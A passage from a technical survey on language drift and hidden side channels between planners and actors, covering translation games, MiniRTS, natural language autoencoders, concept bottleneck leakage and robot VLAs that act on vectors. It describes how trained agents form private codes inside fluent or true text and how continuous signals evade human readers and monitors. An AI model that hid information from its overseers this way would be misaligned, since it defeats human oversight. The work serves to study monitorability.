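The VLA almost always failed when the request named a different object in a familiar scene. This fits the finding that models can do well on LIBERO from the image alone. In the program, the object's name is an argument to a function, so a new request produces a different program. CaP-Agent0 still failed more than four times out of five on most of these tests, and it was no better than π0.5 when only the positions of objects had changed.

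Results on another simulated benchmark, RoboDojo, are closer. Ge and colleagues report 60.0% for Claude Opus 5.5 with code tools, compared with 58.1% for the best learned policy on the public leaderboard. The two followed different protocols, and 25 episodes are far too few for a two-point gap to be meaningful. The tools needed no robot training data. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) gives coding agents the same kind of observations as learned policies, which would allow a fairer comparison, but leaves that comparison to future work.

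Seven members of Fu and colleagues' team wrote, tested and debugged scripts for seven tasks, and these scripts succeeded in 88.5% of trials on average. None of the 12 language models matched this with a single program written without feedback. CaP-Agent0, which had several attempts, did about as well as the human-written scripts or better on four of the seven tasks.

In video games, language models can write an entire controller in code. *Code to Control* (2026) reports that such a controller scored +18 on Pong, while an agent that calls a language model for each move scored −17. Finding the controller took seven calls to the language model and 25,312 steps of play, compared with 20 million steps for the strongest baseline trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. The controller picks a move in 11.4 microseconds, the PPO network in 76.5 microseconds, and the agent that calls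 the language model for each move in 1.29 seconds. Pong has few objects and simple rules, so these results are weak evidence of how well the method would work in a kitchen.

### Programs that are exact but hard to read

One motive for writing policies as code is that people struggle to understand, verify and debug neural networks, as Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, argue. Short rules do help. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) gives an example from factory scheduling, where a learned program gives priority to the job with the most work remaining if

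1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0

AO stands for the operations available and ST for the variation in their durations. A reader can see that more variation counts against this choice. If the other four features were zero, the choice would change at ST = 1.00 / 1.84 ≈ 0.54. In practice, predicting the choice requires all five values, and a program with hundreds of such conditions would be too long to work through by hand. The paper leaves studies with human readers to future work.

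The length of a robot program depends on the functions it can call. Fu and colleagues found that average success rose as they gave the models more ready-made functions. Programs that use these functions are short, but the functions hide much of the behaviour. With only basic functions, the model has to write out how to find the object, calculate a grasp and move the joints. The text then determines more of the action but is harder to follow.

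*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) is an extreme case of this approach, in which a language model writes all the weights of a small neural network directly as text. The text specifies the policy completely, with no hidden training step, but a person can learn almost nothing from reading it.

Gross therefore uses a program called a model checker instead of a reader. The checker takes a mathematical model of the environment and a requirement, such as completing two transport jobs, and calculates the exact probability that the policy will meet the requirement. All 18 policies, written by two language models for three environments, reached the best possible probability before any correction. Model checking can replace reading where someone can state the requirement and model the environment exactly. For the table with the red block,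 someone would have to model the detector's errors and how the gripper slips.

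## How joint training changes what the messages mean

In the example with the red and blue blocks, joint training made "red" mean "left", whereas training can't change how Python runs a program. Experiments with real sentences show similar changes in meaning, and they also show that text can still read like ordinary English after it stops being accurate.

### From French to German by way of English

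Translation is convenient for studying drift because researchers can check every message against a correct translation. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) had one network translate French image captions into English and a second translate that English into German. The second network received only the English, so the English was a strict bottleneck. Each network had already learned its half of the task from transcripts of talks. In joint training, the second network learned to predict the correct German translation, and the first received more reward when the second assigned that translation a higher probability. Lee and colleagues used correct English versions of the captions only for evaluation.

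The table gives BLEU scores, which measure how closely the wording of a translation matches a reference.

| Training on the captions | English message | Final German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| German translator only | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both, no constraint | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both, with a language-model constraint | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Both, with language-model and image constraints | 23.7 | 27.9 |

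Without constraints, joint training raised the German score by 8 points and lowered the English score by 15. A caption about an old man in a black jacket became "a old teaching black watching on the table", followed by "table" several more times. The German translation still described an older man in black looking at the table. In one model, "punk" came to mean "child". It appeared in 15 of the 35 captions where the English reference has "child", and the German translations in the published examples correctly use "kind". No training text linked "punk" and "child", so the networks must have developed this convention themselves.

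The language-model constraint adds a second term to the first network's reward:

R = log p(German | message) + β log p(message)

The added term is the log-probability of the message under a language model trained on ordinary English, and β sets its weight. This term does not depend on the French sentence, so a fluent message scores well even if it is a wrong translation. Lee and colleagues imagine two networks that express "2 elephants and 1 lion" as "democracy is a political system".

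BLEU mixes fluency with accuracy, but counting words by part of speech separates them fairly well. The messages contained 57% of the reference's determiners (words like "a" and "the") without the constraint and 72% with it. The share of the reference's nouns they contained hardly changed, from 38% to 39%, and the share of its adjectives fell from 32% to 21%. The man with the black jacket became "a old man in a jacket", which is nearly good English but leaves out the colour.

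The image constraint rewards messages that a separate network can match to the right picture. It raised the shares to 43% for nouns and 33% for adjectives, and the jacket was black again. Training the language model on image captions instead of Wikipedia text also helped, and the English score reached 25.1 without any image constraint.

The constraints also improved the German output, so better performance did not require drift here. The unconstrained networks had learned a worse code than English.

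### True captions with a private meaning

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) calls a loss of fluency "structural drift" and a loss of accuracy "semantic drift". It adds "pragmatic drift", where the listener interprets a message differently from how a person would. In the paper's game, a speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes and a listener has to pick the right one. The table compares the accuracy of the listener trained with the speaker to that of human listeners on pairs of similar scenes, where guessing would score 50%.

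| How the speaker learned | Trained listener | Human listener |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, with invented symbols | 98% | 50% |
| Captioning only, no reward | 77% | 78% |
| Captioning, then reward | 82% | 62% |
| Captioning, then reward with a fluency penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Frozen captioner, reward trains the choice among 20 captions | 92% | 81% |

After training on the reward, the captioning model produced text like "it is camping camping". A penalty for moving away from its original word probabilities made the text fluent again. People still understood these messages less well than captions from a model that had never trained on the reward. One fluent message, "mike is sitting on the tent", was false.

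Freezing the captioner helped more but did not fully solve the problem. The part that chose among its captions was still learning, and for one scene it selected "the tent is in the tree", where "tree" stood for the ground.

Lazaridou and colleagues then removed structural and semantic drift by letting the speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target scene. When the reward trained the choice of caption but not the vision networks, the trained listener was right 88% of the time and human listeners 92%. When the reward also trained both agents' vision networks, the trained listener's accuracy rose to 96%, while human listeners' accuracy fell slightly, to 88%.

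In one round the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. A person could only guess which scene was meant, but the trained listener picked correctly. The caption might have come to mean that Mike's hat was yellow, or that the image was darker. Telling two scenes apart takes one bit, which the speaker can send by choosing between two true captions. A private convention like this is a side channel inside the text, and checking whether each sentence is true would not reveal it.

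With a fixed listener, which can't adapt to the speaker, human success rose from 69% to 75% for the speaker with the fluency penalty and from 81% to 86% for the speaker that chose among captions. It fell from 71% to 68% for a speaker that learned captioning and the game together.

### A signalling game with two parameters

Jacob and colleagues worked out when drift occurs in a much simpler game. A planner sees a triangle or a square, equally often, and sends "push red" or "push blue". The actor receives only this message and pushes a button. The pair earns a reward if the actor pushes red after a triangle or blue after a square, whatever the message was.

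Let θ_I be the probability that the planner names the right button, and θ_E the probability that the actor pushes the button named. The pair succeeds if both follow English or both reverse it, so training maximises

J = ½ θ_I θ_E + ½ (1 − θ_I)(1 − θ_E)

The factor of ½ affects only the speed of learning. The gradients are

∂J/∂θ_I = θ_E − ½

∂J/∂θ_E = θ_I − ½

Training therefore makes the actor more likely to follow the planner's instructions only while those instructions are right more than half the time. If they are usually wrong, the actor gets more reward by doing the opposite.

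When both parameters follow their gradients in very small steps, θ_I + θ_E − 1 moves away from zero at a rate proportional to its size, so if it starts below zero, it keeps falling. This gives Proposition 1: if θ_I + θ_E < 1 at the start, the parameters drift until θ_E = 0 and the actor reverses every message.

Suppose θ_I = 0.3 and θ_E = 0.6. The actor starts on the right side of one half, but the sum is only 0.9. With t for training time, the solution is

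θ_I(t) = ½ − 0.05 eᵗ − 0.15 e⁻ᵗ

θ_E(t) = ½ − 0.05 eᵗ + 0.15 e⁻ᵗ

until a parameter reaches 0, where it stays.

| Training time t | Planner, θ_I | Actor, θ_E | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 46% |
| 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 53% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 77% |
| 2.33 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The planner improves slightly at first, because the actor still obeys more than half the time. But the actor gets worse faster, and once it obeys less than half the time, both move towards the reversed code. The success rate rises throughout, so someone watching only the reward would see nothing wrong. If the planner had started at 0.5 instead, the sum would have been 1.1 and the pair would have ended up using English correctly.

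Proposition 2 adds a second planner with the opposite task, blue for a triangle and red for a square. Both planners use the same actor. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the probabilities that they send "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square, so that correct English means θ₁ = 1 for the original task and θ₂ = 0 for the new one. The actor's gradient becomes

½ (θ₁ − θ₂)

If both planners start at 0.3, this is zero, because the same habit is wrong for one task and right for the other. The actor therefore stays at 0.6 at first. Since it follows messages more often than not, each planner gets more reward by naming the correct button for its task, so θ₁ rises and θ₂ falls. The difference between them then raises the actor's value to 1. Jacob and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the planners start alike and θ_E starts above one half, however poor the planners are.

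The reversed code would still earn full reward on both tasks, so the second task doesn't make drift less rewarding. It only cancels the planners' initial influence on the actor, which is why the planners have to start alike. Starting from θ₁ = 0.2, θ₂ = 0.4 and θ_E = 0.6, the same equations take the actor's parameter to 0. The proof also covers only agents with a single parameter each, and Jacob and colleagues leave more complex agents to future work.

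### Orders for swordmen that produced spearmen

They then tested the idea in the strategy game MiniRTS. The planner can only pick from a fixed list of human instructions, so the messages stay fluent throughout training and only their meaning can drift. After the planner and actor had learned to imitate people, reinforcement learning rewarded them only for winning.

In joint training, one planner and one actor trained together under the original rules. In multitask training, three planners shared one actor, and each planned for a version of the game with different unit strengths. To check whether the messages had drifted in meaning, Jacob and colleagues also paired each trained actor with the planner trained only to imitate people. The table gives win rates against a pool of scripted opponents under the original rules.

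| Training of the actor | Games per version | With its own planner | With the imitation planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | – | 30.3% | 30.3% |
| Joint | 15,000 | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Multitask | 15,000 | 76.5% | 60.7% |
| Joint | 45,000 | 86.9% | 59.2% |
| Multitask | 45,000 | 90.6% | 67.2% |

At 15,000 games per version, the multitask actor won 60.7% of games with the unfamiliar planner, compared with 48.4% for the other actor. This is only weak evidence of less drift, because the multitask actor also won more with its own planner, and switching planners lowered both actors' win rates by similar amounts, about 16 and 17 points.

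Comparing agents with the same total practice is more informative. Three versions trained for 15,000 games each total 45,000 games, as many as the longer joint run. The jointly trained actor won 10 points more than the multitask actor when paired with its own planner, but this lead disappeared with the imitation planner. Some of the lead may have come from better strategy by the actor's own planner, but we would also expect this result if the pair had developed conventions that another planner doesn't share.

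Jacob and colleagues tested this more directly by giving randomly chosen instructions to the jointly trained actor and the multitask actor. They kept the cases where the instruction ordered a particular kind of unit and the actor produced some unit. For each kind ordered, they calculated how often the actor produced each kind. If an actor always built the kind ordered, the probabilities of all other kinds would add up to 0. Each kind ordered can add at most 1 to this total, which was 2.98 for the jointly trained actor and 1.98 for the multitask actor. Multitask training therefore reduced the mismatch by about a third. Some of the mismatch may date from the imitation stage, but they give no comparable figure for that stage.

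The meaning of "swordman" shifted more than that of other unit names, and the actor often built spearmen when told to build swordmen. Jacob and colleagues suggest that spearmen are slightly stronger overall in this game, so an actor that misread the order won more often, and training reinforced the mistake. This could also explain why multitask training helped. In one of the other versions of the game, swordmen can attack dragons and spearmen can't, so the same misreading would lose games.

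A person who reads "build swordman" would then expect the wrong army, even though the agent is playing better than before. Language drift also varies in degree and depends partly on chance, because training reinforces whichever errors happen to improve play.

### Drift in large language models

A language model that trains on its own reasoning is both planner and actor, so how it writes the text and how it reads it change together. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) studies reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. On tasks new to the model, its language drifted further under this training than under supervised training. Copies trained from different random seeds also became less legible to one another, a sign that each had drifted in its own direction.

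The same paper proves that limiting this drift also limits the expected reward. The proof concerns the reward a model could reach in principle, and unconstrained training may settle on something worse, as it did with the French captions. The proof is therefore compatible with the results of Lee and colleagues, whose constraints improved the German.

Natural language autoencoders put a strict text bottleneck under much the same pressure. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed them at Anthropic to study what goes on inside language models (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). An activation is the list of numbers that one layer of a model computes at a given point in a text. One model, the verbalizer, receives an activation and describes it in up to about 500 tokens. Another, the reconstructor, has to rebuild the activation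 from the description alone. The verbalizer corresponds to the planner and the reconstructor to the actor. The model under study never reads the description, so the text is a measurement of that model and doesn't affect its decisions.

Training minimises the average squared distance between the activation h and its reconstruction:

L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here z is the description, AR is the reconstructor, and h has been scaled to length 1. As in the translation experiment, the writer learns from a reward that depends on the reader's success, and the reader learns by ordinary prediction. This loss doesn't require z to be readable or true. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving.

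Fraser-Taliente and colleagues responded with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets and described which features a language model would use to predict the next word. Before joint training began, the verbalizer learned to produce these descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. A penalty then kept the verbalizer close to this style. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the penalty compares the verbalizer's next-token probabilities with those it had after the warm start. This penalty resembles the fluency penalty in the game with two scenes, which restored grammar better than it restored accuracy.

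The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0 and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. The warm start reached 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. The descriptions also became more useful for recovering known facts about the input, such as a user's occupation. Over the same period, however, the quality of the writing declined steadily, and false claims about the input stayed common.

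Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a hidden code by rewriting the descriptions before the reconstructor read them. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the variance explained only slightly, and the drop didn't grow over training. Removing contradictions or cutting the text to two or three sentences lowered it much more, but those changes also remove ordinary information. They conclude there is little evidence of hidden codes, though they think enough further optimisation would probably produce one.

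These tests can rule out codes that depend on exact wording, order or language, but they are less suited to detecting codes in the content. A paraphrase of "Mike has a hat" would still mention a hat, and a trained listener could still take it to mean the yellow one.

### False descriptions that still work

Claims that are false when read as ordinary English can help the reconstructor. Deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction most, but deleting false claims about the right subject harmed it more than deleting unrelated claims. Such a false claim might name a king from the right dynasty whom the text never mentions. The differences were noisy for individual texts.

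*How robust are natural language autoencoders* took this further by using deliberately false descriptions from Claude in the warm start. It compared the result with a normal warm start on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Claude also judged how many of the resulting claims were true of the input text.

| Warm start | FVE before joint training | FVE after | Plausible claims before | Plausible claims after |
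|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary descriptions | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False descriptions | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders ended up almost equally good at reconstruction, although almost none of the text that one of them wrote was plausible. Joint training also made the normal autoencoder less accurate than it was at the start.

Even when Claude made up the rest of a description, it usually quoted the last word of the input correctly. An autoencoder trained on only the final paragraph of each description, which deals with that last word, reached 0.67, so a few correct words may account for most of the reconstruction. The false claims may also vary with the subject in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn. Either way, the false sentences need not hide an elaborate code, and good reconstruction is poor evidence that the description as a whole is true.

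Training removed text that didn't help reconstruction. When every description in the warm start ended with a call to destroy Carthage, that sentence disappeared within 100 training steps, probably because it took up space in the length limit. The same pressure doesn't apply to a false claim that helps reconstruction by varying with the activation.

The result comes from one small model and may exaggerate the problem for larger ones. According to the same account, the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 made plausible claims about the theme of a text 64% of the time and about details 24% of the time. It explained only 0.61 of the variance, less than either of the small autoencoders, so accuracy and reconstruction don't rise together across models either.

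*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents this as the difference between identifying an activation and describing it. It cites a similar system by Slava Chalnev, whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Identifying one of 1,000 takes about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000), which a paragraph can supply even if most of its claims are wrong. But simple linear classifiers were better than Chalnev's system at determining what the activations were about.

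Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, followed 12 autoencoders for another small model through 500 steps of training. Scores on all their tests rose in the first 100 steps. After that, some scores kept rising and reconstruction improved, but the descriptions became worse at indicating when a book was written and how the model had solved a maths problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training replaces information that helps reconstruction little with information that helps it more, regardless of how useful that information is to a person.

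They also tried rewarding accuracy directly, much as Lee and colleagues had done with images. A language model checked the verbalizer's claims against the input, and training rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. Fifty steps of this at the end of training made the descriptions substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. Applying the reward throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges, which made them harder to fault but less useful.

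## Continuous signals that travel alongside the text

To write "red", a language model computes a long list of numbers, converts the list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and then picks one token. An engineer can connect the actor at any of these points. If the actor is connected before the token is picked, the screen still shows "red", but the actor receives numbers that a person never sees. The words can keep their ordinary meaning, so this problem is separate from semantic drift.

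### How much fits into a word and into a vector

One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most

log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits

A vector of 2,048 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, has room for

2,048 × 16 = 32,768 bits

One such vector has as much room as a text of almost 2,000 tokens.

However, these figures, like the 9 bits for the MiniRTS instructions, are only upper limits on how much information the signals carry. Many of the possible vectors differ so little that the actor would ignore the difference. For the arm with two blocks, the action depends on a single bit, which a word can carry as well as a vector can.

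In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied COCONUT, a method in which a language model feeds its own hidden states (vectors of numbers inside the network) back in as input instead of writing out reasoning steps. They found that the model hardly used these vectors. When they swapped each question's five vectors for those of another, randomly chosen question, LLaMA 3 8B's accuracy on a multiple-choice exam was 60.9% before the swap and 61.0% after. Swapping written reasoning in the same way lowered accuracy from 62.8% to 43.4%. Across four models, swapping the vectors changed 8% to 23% of answers, while swapping the text changed 53% to 75%.

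The models had learned this way of reasoning on logic puzzles, so the vectors may have been of little use for exam questions. The result still shows that we can't judge a channel by its size and have to measure what passes through it.

### Hidden states and attention caches

The most direct route takes the planner's hidden states to the actor.

```
image → planner → hidden states → actor → action
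                        ↓
                      words → person
```

Most language models are transformers, which compute two vectors, a key and a value, for every token at every layer. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the earlier keys and takes a weighted sum of the corresponding values. The model caches the keys and values so that it doesn't have to compute them again. An action module can save time by reading this cache instead of processing the image and text from scratch.

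But the cache entry for "red" holds much more than the word, because the network computed it from everything that came earlier, including the image. Suppose the planner writes "pick up the red block" in two scenes, one with the block on the left and one with it on the right. The cache entries for that sentence can differ between the scenes, and an actor without a camera could use the difference to reach for the correct side. Hiding the image's entries from the actor isn't enough to prevent this, because the entries for the words already depend on them.

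A cache can also mislead someone who tests the system. If an engineer changes "red" to "blue" on the screen but leaves the cache unchanged, the arm will still go to the red block.

### Probabilities in place of the chosen word

The planner can also pass on its probabilities instead of the token it picked.

```
image → planner → red 0.9, blue 0.1 → actor → action
                        ↓
                      "red" → person
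```

Probabilities sent with the words can convey more than doubt about those words. SayCan's feasibility scores were also numbers next to a readable label, and they could reverse the choice of skill. If the planner trains together with the arm that has no camera and is told only the colour of the wanted block, the planner could learn to give "red" a probability of 0.9 when the red block is on the left and 0.6 when it is on the right. The screen would show "red" both times, but the arm's success rate would rise from 50% to 100%, as it did with the drifted code. Unlike in that case, every printed word would be true, so a reader who checked the text against the table would find nothing wrong.

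### Training through a softened choice

Probabilities often enter a system because they make training easier. A tiny change in the planner's weights usually leaves the chosen word the same, so the actor's error gives no gradient that would show the planner how to improve. The translation experiments with French captions avoided this problem by using rewards. Another solution, Gumbel-softmax, replaces the choice with a smooth approximation. For word i with probability pᵢ, it draws a random number gᵢ from a fixed distribution (the Gumbel distribution) and computes a weight

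yᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ) / τ)

The word with the largest weight is an ordinary random draw from the planner's probabilities. Lowering the temperature τ moves that word's weight closer to 1 and the others closer to 0. If "red" has probability 0.7 and "blue" 0.3, and the random numbers are 0.2 and 0.5, the weights are 0.63 and 0.37 at τ = 1, and 0.996 and 0.004 at τ = 0.1.

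```
training:  planner → 63% "red" + 37% "blue" → actor
run time:  planner → "red" → actor
```

In training, the actor reads the blend, which is a continuous signal. The side channel stays open at run time unless the designers switch to single words, and the actor may then do worse because it learned to read blends. Lowering the temperature brings the blend closer to a single word but doesn't fully remove the signal, since a weight of 0.996 still differs from one of 0.998.

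Even during training, the straight-through method gives the actor a single discrete word. Only the backward pass treats the choice of word as if it were continuous.

```
forward:   planner → "red" → actor → action
backward:  planner ← gradient through the blend ← actor
```

Straight-through training closes a side channel, because no continuous signal reaches the actor. However, the gradient gives the planner an estimate of how each alternative word would have changed the actor's error. This makes it easier for the two to develop a private code, so the pressure towards semantic drift remains.

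### Measured leakage in concept bottleneck models

Researchers have measured this kind of leakage most carefully in image classifiers with named concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) introduced the design. One network, g, predicts concepts from an image, such as whether a knee x-ray shows bone spurs. A second, f, predicts a label such as the severity of arthritis from the concepts alone. The concepts are usually soft, meaning that f receives a score or probability and not a plain yes or no. The two networks can train in three ways:

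- Independent: g learns to predict the concepts, and f learns to predict the label from the true concepts.
- Sequential: g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions.
- Joint: both learn together, with a loss that adds up the errors on labels and concepts.

The 2020 paper found that all three were about as accurate as ordinary networks. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, suspected that this was partly because the scores carried information beyond the concepts. They trained models to grade knee x-rays using only one of the ten concepts at a time, and compared each with a predictor given that concept's true value. The table shows the error in the predicted grade, so lower is better.

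| What predicts the grade | One concept (range over ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint model | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential model | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent model | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

A score that held only information about the concept could hardly predict the grade better than the concept's true value does. Each of the joint model's ten concept scores, used alone, predicted the grade much better than the true value did, and with barely more error than all ten together. Each score must therefore have carried extra information from the image. Margeloiu and colleagues consider the sequential and independent models similar to the true concepts, but the sequential model had a slightly lower error than the true values for nine of the ten concepts, which suggests that it leaked a little too.

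Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that sequential training leaks information. Their task was to tell odd from even handwritten digits using two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". The images contained no fours or fives, so both concepts were always false, and a classifier given only their true values would be right half the time. The classifier given the concept network's predicted probabilities was right 69% of the time, even though that network had finished training before the odd-or-even task was introduced.

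The probabilities help tell odd digits from even ones because they vary with how much an image looks like a four. This puts the images in an order that happens to follow the main direction in which they differ from one another. Position along that direction alone is enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time. The concept network wasn't trained to pass on this information, but does so because it reports a degree instead of a yes or no.

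In a third test, the ceiling is exact. Three independent coin tosses decide the label, which is yes if at least two of them come up heads. Someone who knows only the first two tosses can be sure of the label when they agree and has to guess when they differ, so the best possible accuracy is

½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 75%

A jointly trained model that had scores for only those two tosses (in the experiment, the signs of two random numbers) exceeded 90%. Each score also carried some information about the third toss, which neither score was meant to represent.

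### Leakage scores and their blind spot

These experiments need a specially built task. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposed scores that work on any dataset where the true concepts are known. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) writes the first of them, concept-task leakage, as

CTLᵢ = max(0, (I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)) / H(y))

where cᵢ is the true value of concept i, ĉᵢ the model's score for it and y the label. The formula takes the information the score gives about the label, subtracts what the true concept gives, and divides by the total uncertainty about the label. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, let y be the side of the wanted block. The colour says nothing about the side, while the probability reveals it completely, so the leakage is (1 − 0) / 1 = 1, the maximum. A second score, interconcept leakage, does the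 same for the information that two concept scores give about each other.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed both for four kinds of model, with one training run each. Concept-task leakage was 0.05 for the standard concept bottleneck model and 0.10 and 0.11 for two variants with richer concept representations. It was only 0.002 for the fourth, ECBM, because that model bypasses its concepts and predicts the label from the image. A low leakage score therefore shows that a channel carries little extra information, but we still have to check that no other channel exists. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats such bypasses as a form of leakage. It also notes that forcing every prediction through the concepts can greatly reduce accuracy, because the listed concepts often don't cover everything the label depends on.

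The scores are also hard to estimate. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested a related measure mainly on synthetic data and found that its stability depends on the classifier used to estimate it.

### How far the results carry over to text

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that a component that predicts a concept may also encode other information. This applies to a planner that passes on hidden states or probabilities. Even if we confirm that the vector behind "red" predicts the colour, we still don't know what else the vector contains.

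The results apply less directly when the actor receives only the chosen words, because a word has no decimal places that could encode the side of the block. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that yes-or-no concepts can also carry more information than people expect. They divided the space of images with random lines, used the side each image fell on as a meaningless concept, and predicted from these concepts whether a digit was even.

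| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from yes or no | Accuracy from soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network that used the pixels reached 99% accuracy. The soft scores always did better than plain answers, but a hundred plain answers to irrelevant questions still gave 78% accuracy. A long reasoning trace resembles the last row because it can contain dozens of true remarks about a scene that each seem irrelevant. A trained actor could combine them in ways a reader wouldn't. "Mike has a hat" was a small example of this.

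Leakage is also harder to measure in text. The formula subtracts the information the true concept gives about the label, but a free sentence has no list of true concepts. One substitute is to compare the trained actor's accuracy with that of people reading the same messages, as Lazaridou and colleagues did, or with that of an unrelated model. However, any gap in accuracy combines the effects of hidden information and differences in reading skill.

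### Planners that pass vectors on purpose

Many robotics designers deliberately build in a continuous signal, as Figure AI did in Helix. In Latent Codes as Bridges (2024), the language model produces a special action token, and the low-level policy takes that token's hidden state as input. Fast-in-Slow (2025) places the fast action module inside the language model, so the two share some layers.

*ThinkAct* (Huang, Wu et al., 2025) describes a system that writes a full reasoning trace but acts on a vector plan. Its planner, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, first writes about the scene and the steps ahead, then produces a plan for the gripper's path. The hidden representation of this plan goes to a much smaller action model, which also receives the camera image and the user's instruction, but not the trace. The trace may still affect the plan, because the planner can draw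 on it, but the image can also shape the plan directly.

On three versions of the simulated benchmark SimplerEnv, ThinkAct's success rate was 11 to 17 points higher than that of the same type of action model without a plan. On LIBERO it scored 84.4%, compared with 76.8%. These gains show that the plan helps, but not that it has to be a vector, since no version gave the action model the plan as words. The action model uses each plan for many steps (75 on LIBERO), so a person has only one trace to read for all of them.

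Speed is the most common reason for leaving words out. Bai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reasoning VLA*, note that robots that write out their reasoning may make fewer than five decisions a second, sometimes only about one. They also argue that reasoning helps because it supplies structured intermediate steps, whatever their form, and that words are a poor match for continuous images and movements. Their model, LaRA-VLA, first learns to reason in text. Training then gradually replaces all the text with vectors, which an action module learns to use, so there is no text to read at run time. Bai and colleagues report up to 90% less delay than with written reasoning, and better results than earlier models.

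The second reason to use continuous signals is that they can carry more detail than text. In *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) point out that a step like "first complete subtask 1" stays the same through many separate movements, so it gives little information about the next one. Their model stores "thoughts" as vectors in its cache and reads them when it acts, without ever turning them into text. On LIBERO-PRO, it succeeded in 64.0% of trials on average, compared with 58.0% for π0.5. It gained most where objects had moved (39.3% compared with 26.8%) or the task had changed (37.1% compared with 24.8%). The two models differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing text with vectors.

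Wu and colleagues want the thoughts to be understandable to other models, not necessarily to people. During training, a second model has to predict the right actions from the same thoughts. But its weights are a running average of the first model's, so the two are similar and would probably share any private code.

| System | What the actor gets from the planner | What a person can read at run time |
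|---|---|---|
| ThinkAct | Hidden representation of a plan | Reasoning trace and planned path |
| LaRA-VLA | Reasoning vectors | No reasoning text |
| Continuous Reasoning | "Thought" vectors | No reasoning text |
| Fast-ThinkAct | Cache entries for a planned path | Planned path and, if wanted, decoded text |

### Is Fast-ThinkAct's text on the path to the action?

*Fast-ThinkAct* (Huang, Man and colleagues, 2026), the last system in the table, is designed for both speed and text. A teacher model writes long traces, and a student model learns to replace each trace with six vectors. From these, the student computes five more tokens, one for each point on the gripper's planned path. The action model reads the cache entries for those five tokens, together with the robot's current state. A separate small language model, the verbalizer, can turn the six vectors into sentences.

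```
image and request → six vectors → five path tokens → action model → movement
                         ↓
                    verbalizer → text → person
```

The text is a side branch, so editing it or switching off the verbalizer would not change how the robot moves. Huang and colleagues report that the verbalizer sometimes produces plausible but inaccurate descriptions, and that this does not affect the robot's actions. Such errors are still a concern for oversight, because a false description could accompany any movement.

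The text influenced the action during training. The student had to produce vectors that led the verbalizer to rate the teacher's best trace as more likely than its worst. Without this requirement, success on LIBERO fell from 89.7% to 88.6%, so the vectors probably hold some of what the text describes. It is unclear how much, because a language model can write a fluent account of picking up a glass from very little information. The published tests measure how well the robot acts and how well the model answers questions, not whether a person could predict a movement from the decoded text.

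The five points of the path are another readable output, and they seem closer to the action. A small network computes them from the final hidden states of the path tokens. Huang and colleagues tried connecting the action model to those same states, but chose the cache of earlier layers because it scored 89.7% on LIBERO, compared with 87.1% for the final states. The earlier layers are further from the computation of the visible path, so the arm could depart from the path shown on the screen.

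The system mostly gains speed. It takes 805 milliseconds, compared with 5,674 for ThinkAct at the same size. Its success rate on LIBERO is also 6.6 points higher than ThinkAct's, but some of this may come from using a different action model. The teacher, which writes out its reasoning in full, is a closer comparison and scored 88.5%, only 1.2 points below the student.

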